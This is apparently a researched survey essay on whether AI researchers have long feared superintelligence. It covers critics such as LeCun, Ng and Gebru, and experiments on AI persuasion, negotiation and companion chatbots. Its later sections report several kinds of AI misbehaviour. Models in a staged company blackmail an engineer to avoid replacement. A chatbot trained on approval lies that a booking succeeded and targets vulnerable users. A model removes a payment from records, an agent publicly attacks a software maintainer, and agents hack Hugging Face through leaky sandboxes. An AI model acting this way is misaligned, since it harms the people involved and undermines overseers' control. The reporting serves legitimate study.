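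Eighty fellows (41%) answered, including Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. None chose the next 10 years. Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

Etzioni reported the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the fellows saw no near-term reason for concern.

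Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had not asked respondents about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll even though he was worried. Most experts may think a catastrophe is decades away, they argued, but if that were a reason to ignore it, people could also ignore climate change. They added that the same figures would support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

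They were right about the inference, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 and dreads it gives the same answer as someone who expects it then and looks forward to it. But their own evidence was weak. They pointed out that more than half of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those authors had replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people, and a bad outcome need not be a catastrophe.

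Etzioni's 2016 poll is still useful as evidence of when researchers expected superintelligence. Most of the eminent researchers he polled expected it eventually, but hardly any expected it within 25 years. In a response that November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

### The claim that superintelligence is impossible

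A quarter of the fellows said "never". The same year, a group of researchers put their names to a report on life in 2030 that said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The report came from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford.

The report's claim astonished Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an IEEE Spectrum article. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument, and Russell asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected that the researchers were uniting to defend AI against what they saw as attacks. He also thought that serious AI researchers had never before taken this position in public. But Samuel came close in 1964,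 when he told *Fortune* that he thought a reasonable copy of the brain was unlikely.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that the idea is incoherent as well as far-fetched. Intelligence has many dimensions, so in his view "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's argument people would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. A machine could likewise be worse than people at some things and still have power over them.

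Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, a pioneer of machine learning, made a milder complaint in an interview with the French newspaper *Libération* (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He said superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" that does harm when it dominates public debate, though he didn't call the idea absurd. He attributed to Hinton the argument that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then make many copies that pool what they learn, until the result is superintelligence. Jordan found none of these steps credible. Yet copying a trained neural network is routine, and engineers have built very capable systems without first working out how the brain works.

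Jordan's argument about the word "superintelligence" is stronger. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that people should call AI "super intelligence" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). If the word covers products already on sale, readers may not be able to tell which systems a warning about superintelligence refers to.

Progress since 2024 has made "never" harder to defend but has not refuted it. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic in the field, said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, on the Korean news site iNews24). Those are large exceptions, since AI researchers spend much of their time on both. But a machine could beat people at both without being better than them in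 practically every field.

### LeCun on the drive to dominate

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems have not gone through, so AI systems won't have that instinct unless somebody builds it in. They also wrote that intelligence doesn't make an animal want to dominate "any more than horns do". Their examples were orangutans, which are clever and largely solitary, and female elephants, which live in close groups without clear hierarchies.

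If this is right, the worry about exploitation is mistaken as well as the worry about takeover, because a system with no goals of its own can't exploit anyone to achieve them. But Bostrom shares LeCun and Zador's main premise. They wrote that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which is nearly his orthogonality thesis. Bostrom and Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence starts from that premise, and LeCun and Zador's essay does not discuss it. Russell summarized the argument in IEEE Spectrum as "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

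Brooks disputes a different step in the argument. He doubts that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people gave it could fail to understand the trouble it was causing them. Loosemore's objection was similar, and Russell's answer that the program might understand the trouble but have no reason to avoid it applies to both.

LeCun also makes an engineering argument, which is harder to dismiss. In a 2016 Facebook post that he marked as not entirely serious, he wrote that a robot takeover would need "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. The argument depends on builders noticing dangerous behaviour and correcting it, as they do with cars, rather than on what goals machines would have by default.

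LeCun used the same argument to explain why OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, "leaky and horribly designed".

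LeCun may well be right about the cause, but his explanation weakens his earlier argument. In 2016 he thought a takeover was unlikely because it would require stupid mistakes, and ten years later he found one of the leading companies making them. His explanation also matches Wiener's warning about an agent that does exactly what somebody asked, with results nobody wanted. The hack doesn't show that the agents had any drive to dominate, and it doesn't contradict what LeCun and Zador wrote about instincts. It does suggest that the people building the machines are less careful than LeCun assumed.

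### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and sat on the AAAI panel that met at Asilomar in 2009, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell answered that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068. He also thought Ng's analogy was wrong, because nobody is sending billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He compared their work instead to planning to move humanity to Mars without asking what people would breathe there.

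The asteroid analogy has a weakness, because astronomers can calculate an orbit and engineers know roughly what they would have to deflect. Someone in 1970 who wanted to make today's language models safe would have had little idea what to work on. McCarthy argued for waiting on these grounds in 1973, which was reasonable while nobody knew how to build the machines.

This objection has weakened more than any of the others. Only six of the 80 fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence by 2041. ESPAI respondents later moved their forecasts to earlier dates, and AI has since advanced faster in mathematics than they expected. Superintelligence could still be a long way off, but researchers now have something to work on, because they can run safety tests on systems that write software and act on their own for hours.

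Ng now relies less on the argument that the danger is distant. In a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at about one in 10 million. The median ESPAI respondent that year put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment over the same period at 5%, which is 500,000 times higher. Differences in wording can't account for much of that gap. In September 2026, Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

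### Distraction from present harms

Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender object for different reasons. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that technology leaders lobby to regulate themselves and market their products as "superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems".

*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes a similar argument from *The AI Con*, a book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They call people who fear AI and people who promote it "two sides of the same coin", because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. They consider the evidence for the frightening scenarios thin or nonexistent.

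A 2023 *Nature* editorial also made the complaint about distraction, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public discussion of risk, uses the editorial as its main example of critics who think existential risk gets too much attention.

Three claims get mixed together here: that the danger is unreal, that talking about it serves the companies, and that talking about it draws attention away from harms such as biased software and false information. The third could be true even if the danger were real, and it is the only one that anybody has tested directly.

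Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality consistent across topics. Participants then rated various dangers from AI.

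If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, people who read headlines about it should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how far the two groups' ratings differed. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
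|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

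Six of the seven differences are the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one of those six is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in how serious people thought the harms would be, disappeared in the larger third experiment. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants had evidently read them. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

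This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more of one fear means less of another. It is weaker evidence about what Gebru and Bender care about most, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money. An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show whether years of talk about extinction have changed how legislators and foundations use that time and money.

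Among researchers, at least, fear of extinction has not displaced other concerns. In the UCL survey, misuse and misinformation both ranked well above existential risk. More capable AI doesn't settle whether that fear distracts from present harms, because it makes those harms more serious too.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the most developed alternative to the superintelligence view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as "a separate species". They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, because organizations are slow to rebuild their work around a new tool. This would give companies and regulators time to apply familiar safeguards, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting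 their access. They argue that a machine designed to make paper clips at any expense would never get control of a factory, because it would first have to prove reliable at less important jobs.

The title of *AI as Normal Technology* has misled many readers. Five months after the paper appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "[n]ormal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

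The psychologist Steven Pinker had earlier argued more simply that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell replied that this culture had also produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He added that when it works, it consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, so it can hardly be a reason for them to keep quiet. Pinker has not changed his mind, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) he still distinguishes AI safety, which he takes seriously, from "AI doom".

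Russell's reply is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want people to look for failures. Their argument is most convincing about hospitals, banks and government offices, which adopt software slowly and can stop using it. It is less convincing about a company that uses AI to improve its own AI. The company can put the system to work before anyone outside buys it or trusts it with anything, and the system's first important job is the one most likely to get out of control. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without first going through years of cautious adoption.

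Narayanan accepts part of this. In July 2026 he gave a keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it". He and people who fear an intelligence explosion therefore disagree largely about how likely one is and how suddenly it would affect the world outside the laboratory.

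The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides belief in imminent superintelligence into a view about where AI is heading and a view about how fast and how far it will go. Recent progress supports the first more clearly than the second. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything people can. That is too simple, because Narayanan and Kapoor could concede the point and still expect institutions to limit what AI is allowed to do.

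### Changes of mind

Most of these critics, including LeCun, Ng, Gebru and Bender, hold much the same views as in 2023. LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded". He too has a commercial interest, since his new company, AMI Labs, is pursuing a different kind of AI.

The best-known changes of mind have been towards worry. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Bengio began warning about the danger the same year and was still doing so in November 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). It is hard to find anyone of their standing who was once alarmed and has stopped worrying. Such people may have gone unnoticed, though, since they have less reason to announce the change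 and journalists have less reason to report it.

The critics' targets have changed as well. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) listed Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates as the people raising the alarm and noted that none of them was an AI researcher. It then quoted Etzioni, who was one, saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". Etzioni's other main target was Bostrom, a philosopher, and LeCun and Zador took their examples from the films *2001* and *The Terminator*. The critics of those years were mostly defending their field against outsiders, which fits poorly with the claim that AI researchers themselves had long been worried. Russell answered by listing Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky, only two of whom were AI researchers in the narrow sense.

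By 2026 the critics were arguing with Hinton, Amodei and the staff of Anthropic. When *Libération* asked Jordan whether Jacob Coxon's fear was common among young researchers, he said "not among researchers". He acknowledged that such talk was common at the AI companies, but said many of the young people there came from philosophy or the humanities and weren't really engineers. Coxon doesn't fit that description, because he worked on pretraining.

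Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the prospect of human extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy. But he defends Coxon against people who had lied about how long he worked at Anthropic, and says Coxon's three years at the two companies presumably put him in a position to testify to what many of his colleagues were thinking.

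## Experiments and observations of AI systems taking advantage of people

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments on whether AI systems can persuade, manipulate, out-bargain or blackmail people. Writers cite these experiments alongside the claim that AI researchers have long worried about superintelligent systems exploiting humans, because they test whether today's systems do what researchers feared. The results aren't evidence of what researchers feared in 1972 or 2009, and none of these systems is a superintelligence. A system that took advantage of somebody was often just following instructions, so for each result it matters whether the advantage served the system's own ends, served the person or company running it, or was a by-product of training.

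### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, left people 11.8 points closer to its position than a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

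Giving the models personal information added only 0.4 points on average, despite a common fear that AI will study each person's weak points and tailor its arguments to them. Telling the models to pack the conversation with facts and evidence worked much better, raising the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. It also made them less accurate. Checkers rated 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims as accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

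An earlier and much smaller trial seems to conflict with that finding about personal information. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher than those of people who debated a human. If 50 in 100 people would have moved towards a human opponent, about 64 would have moved towards GPT-4. Without the information, the odds were only 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

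With 150 debates in each condition, though, the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. The trial is too small to measure how much of GPT-4's success came from knowing about its opponents. The larger experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that this knowledge adds little, at least on British political questions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had the strongest human competition. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to research the topics, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also recruited professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions compared with a control conversation, and how much more the AI systems changed them.

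| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't help them significantly. The AI normally wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write, rather than from special insight into people.

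In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

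Changing somebody's mind with accurate facts isn't manipulation, let alone exploitation. The case is less clear when the facts are wrong and arrive faster than anyone can check them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. But the AI always argued for a position or charity people had assigned it, so any advantage it took served its operator. A system with goals of its own could presumably use the same ability, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention that one might sway the people who audit it. It would first have to get their attention, however, whereas the participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation.

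### Bargaining through unequal agents

Bargaining is a more direct test, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where AI agents haggled over cars, electronics and houses for imaginary clients. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. For comparison, the researchers had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, play both sides.

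Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than in that even match, and weaker sellers accepted prices 7% to 14% lower. On a $20,000 car, that would cost a buyer $200 to $400 and a seller $1,400 to $2,800. But the percentages may not carry over to cars. The average price in the even match was about $1.4 million, so expensive houses must have dominated the results.

The buying agents had instructions to keep their budget private unless they had to reveal it, but many disclosed it as soon as the seller's agent asked. The seller's agent then quoted a price near that budget, even when the price was above the list price, and the buying agent accepted. A human salesman who did this to a confused customer would be exploiting them in the ordinary sense, but here the buyer was software and there was no real customer.

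Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then advertised and haggled for them on Slack without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

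For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each gap was about 12% or 13% of the price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, the same owner sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

Anthropic reported that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had used both models in the mixed runs, 17 ranked their results from Opus higher and 11 ranked their results from Haiku higher.

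The fairness ratings support Anthropic's conclusion, but the rankings support it less well. The 17 to 11 split could mean that a few people had noticed, and 28 people are too few to tell. Goods changed hands only in the run where everybody had Opus, so nobody had actually lost anything. Someone who had actually sold a bike for $38 and then heard about the $65 would have had more reason to complain.

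Each agent in this market worked for its own client, so the people who happened to have Opus gained at their colleagues' expense without knowing it or having to ask for it. After Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, employees who told their agents to bargain hard got no detectably better prices than those who wanted to seem nice.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told AI negotiators what the other side cared about most. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They would offer the other side something it valued without getting something they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. The theoretical papers on superintelligence generally assume that a system able to model people will also be able to use the model, but these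 agents often failed to do so.

### Companion chatbots that discourage goodbyes

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Most earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave.

The researchers collected 200 of each app's replies to goodbyes and looked for emotional pressure, such as guilt, neediness or hints about something the user would miss. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

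GPT-4o, not a real person, played the user in what the abstract calls "real farewells". It exchanged four messages with the chatbot, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The apps' replies were real, and they came after very little conversation, so the pressure doesn't depend on a long relationship.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

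| Jessie's reply | Further messages from participant | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.6 | 63 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| It protests that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 |
| It exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.9 | 42 |

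The promise of one more thing made people curious, while the other messages tended to make them angry enough to reply. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Three-quarters of the people who replied said again that they were leaving, and more than two in five were polite. After Jessie pleaded repeatedly, one person told it to take care of itself too.

An extra minute or so of chat is a small harm, and paid study participants aren't much like a lonely person who hears these lines every night. In three sets of real chats, with Flourish and two other chatbots, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, which means many users give an app no chance to use such lines.

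The pressure relies on people's manners and sympathy to keep them in a conversation they have decided to leave, much as a casino offers a free bet to a gambler who is about to go. The company gets more of their time. The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote but didn't establish why they wrote it. A company could have instructed its chatbot to plead, or trained it to keep conversations going without checking how it did so. Some of the characters may be imitating clingy lovers from fiction. The tactics may also be bad for business, since in a further experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

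### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in a simulation that training can produce manipulation nobody asked for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and trained it further to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models.

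In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as going back to drugs, as they might tell a therapist. The researchers had these users give a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them to do so.

That isn't very surprising if every user rewards bad advice. So the researchers had only 2% of users reward it, and gave those users background details suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the vulnerable users to do harmful things and gave everybody else sensible answers, because that combination earned the most approval. It still did this when the background details no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible.

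Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change because the chatbot treated most people well. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect on the behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the total.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking system failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking people out of the trip, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

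This is close to McCarthy's 1972 example of a machine that controls the person with the reward button instead of pleasing them. The chatbot's plans were much more modest, since training covered only one or two exchanges at a time. When the researchers let it reason in private before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is poor evidence of a motive.

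The developers in the simulation wanted satisfied users, but training produced a chatbot that preyed on some of them. Although no operator intended this harm, the chatbot's behavior fits the ordinary meaning of taking unfair advantage of a weakness. Whether the chatbot did so for its own ends depends on whether a tendency to seek approval, acquired in training, counts as an end.

No people took part in the study, which is its main limitation. The researchers decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harmful advice, then showed that the model learned to identify them during training. They argue that a small share of real users would probably reward such advice too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators and found that training models on people's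 approval made them better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. That study partly confirms the result, but it involved a milder kind of deception and no targeting of vulnerable people.

### Blackmail in a staged company

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" came closest to showing a system that used a person's weakness to protect itself. In its best-known test, a model working for a fictional company learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or threaten to reveal the affair.

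Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a deliberately extreme version of the test, the researchers gave models the chance to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

Blackmail is coercion as well as exploitation, and the engineer would have understood what was happening. The apparent motive, staying switched on, was the one Omohundro had predicted. The percentages measure how often the models resorted to blackmail in a scenario that the researchers had written to make it tempting, not how often these models blackmail their users.

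A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's own models had done it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the models' safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with nothing about acting alone with access to tools. In the staged company, the models fell back on what they had learned earlier from human writing and treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story about an AI.

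Two findings support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave, along with stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to be about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues think the models most likely picked up their expectations of AI from science fiction. Writers spent a century imagining machines that turn on their makers, and the models learned from those stories. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the test partly measured the influence of that old fear, and the blackmail would be closer to playing a part than to pursuing a goal, though it would do a real engineer much the same harm.

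The Jerusalem Post reported that every Claude model since Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had stopped blackmailing in the test. This is weak evidence that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 have better character, because Anthropic had trained both on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

The result is more impressive when the training didn't resemble the test. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI explained its reasoning. This worked as well as training on imitation blackmail scenarios, with about 1/28 of the data.

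Newer models still misbehave in other ways. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models from six companies in new simulations. In some, a model coached a human colleague to disclose confidential information that it couldn't disclose itself. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional founder who was closing down his company. It drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, then removed the payment from the records when he asked. It refused only when he wanted to rewrite the board minutes. In this case the AI was serving its user, and the victims were the investors.

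Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, so the results don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

They also describe a case that happened to a real person outside any experiment. A volunteer who helped maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts, rejected code submitted by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code. Somebody had presumably set the agent to work on software, so the goal of getting its code accepted may have come from its operator, even if the method did not. This is a single incident, and the agent used public embarrassment rather than a secret as leverage.

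## Whether the usual citations support the claim

Writers who say that AI researchers have long feared superintelligence usually support the claim with a citation, a statistic or some famous names. The table traces four examples to their sources. The examples are a 2016 paper by Menezes, a 2016 reply to Oren Etzioni by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a 2023 essay in *Time*, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025.

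| Passage | What it asserts | What the evidence contains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menezes | "Many researchers and others" have been warning of an existential threat, which echoes Turing and Minsky | A journal editorial, a newspaper article, a popular book, Turing's talk and a textbook's account of Minsky | Only one of the five named authors of the recent warnings was an AI researcher |
| Time | "Nearly half of 731 leading AI researchers" see at least a 10% chance of an "extremely negative outcome" | 738 people took the survey, 559 answered this question, and 48% gave at least 10% | The number is wrong, and "leading" describes people who had published at one of two conferences |
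| *An International Agreement* | A "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat | A statement about extinction, a survey in which 38% gave at least 10%, and remarks by Bengio and three company heads | None of these measures agreement that the threat is significant |
| Dafoe and Russell | Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky pointed to the risks | All four did | None, unless somebody uses the list to describe a profession |

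The popular book Menezes cites is by the film-maker James Barrat, and Russell wrote the newspaper article with three physicists. The newspaper's headline was "are we taking AI seriously enough?", which does little to suggest that AI researchers were already worried. Menezes cites only Russell and Norvig's textbook for Minsky's concern, although Minsky's 1984 afterword would have supported the point better. Menezes also dates Turing's 1951 talk to 1948.

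These slips don't affect Menezes's argument that a superintelligence would eventually rewrite its goal so that the goal was always satisfied, and then do nothing. The sentence about warnings only introduces the subject, and authors probably check such sentences less carefully than the ones their argument depends on.

The figure in Time comes from the 2022 round of ESPAI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses in total, some of them partial. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* gives a count of 559 for this question, and 48% of 559 is about 268 people. The question was about machines that outdo people at every task, so the essay's phrase "human-level AI" understates what respondents had to imagine.

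It is also doubtful that the respondents were "leading" researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 round and told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) partly supports this. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Their opinions hardly differed, though: 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people who had worked in their field for twenty years or more, the share was 48%. That is still a large share, but because it is somewhat lower than the rest, the survey is weaker evidence of a *long-standing* worry.

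The Time essay contradicts the usual claim where it states that "surprisingly few academics have seriously engaged" with the question of what happens if AI research succeeds.

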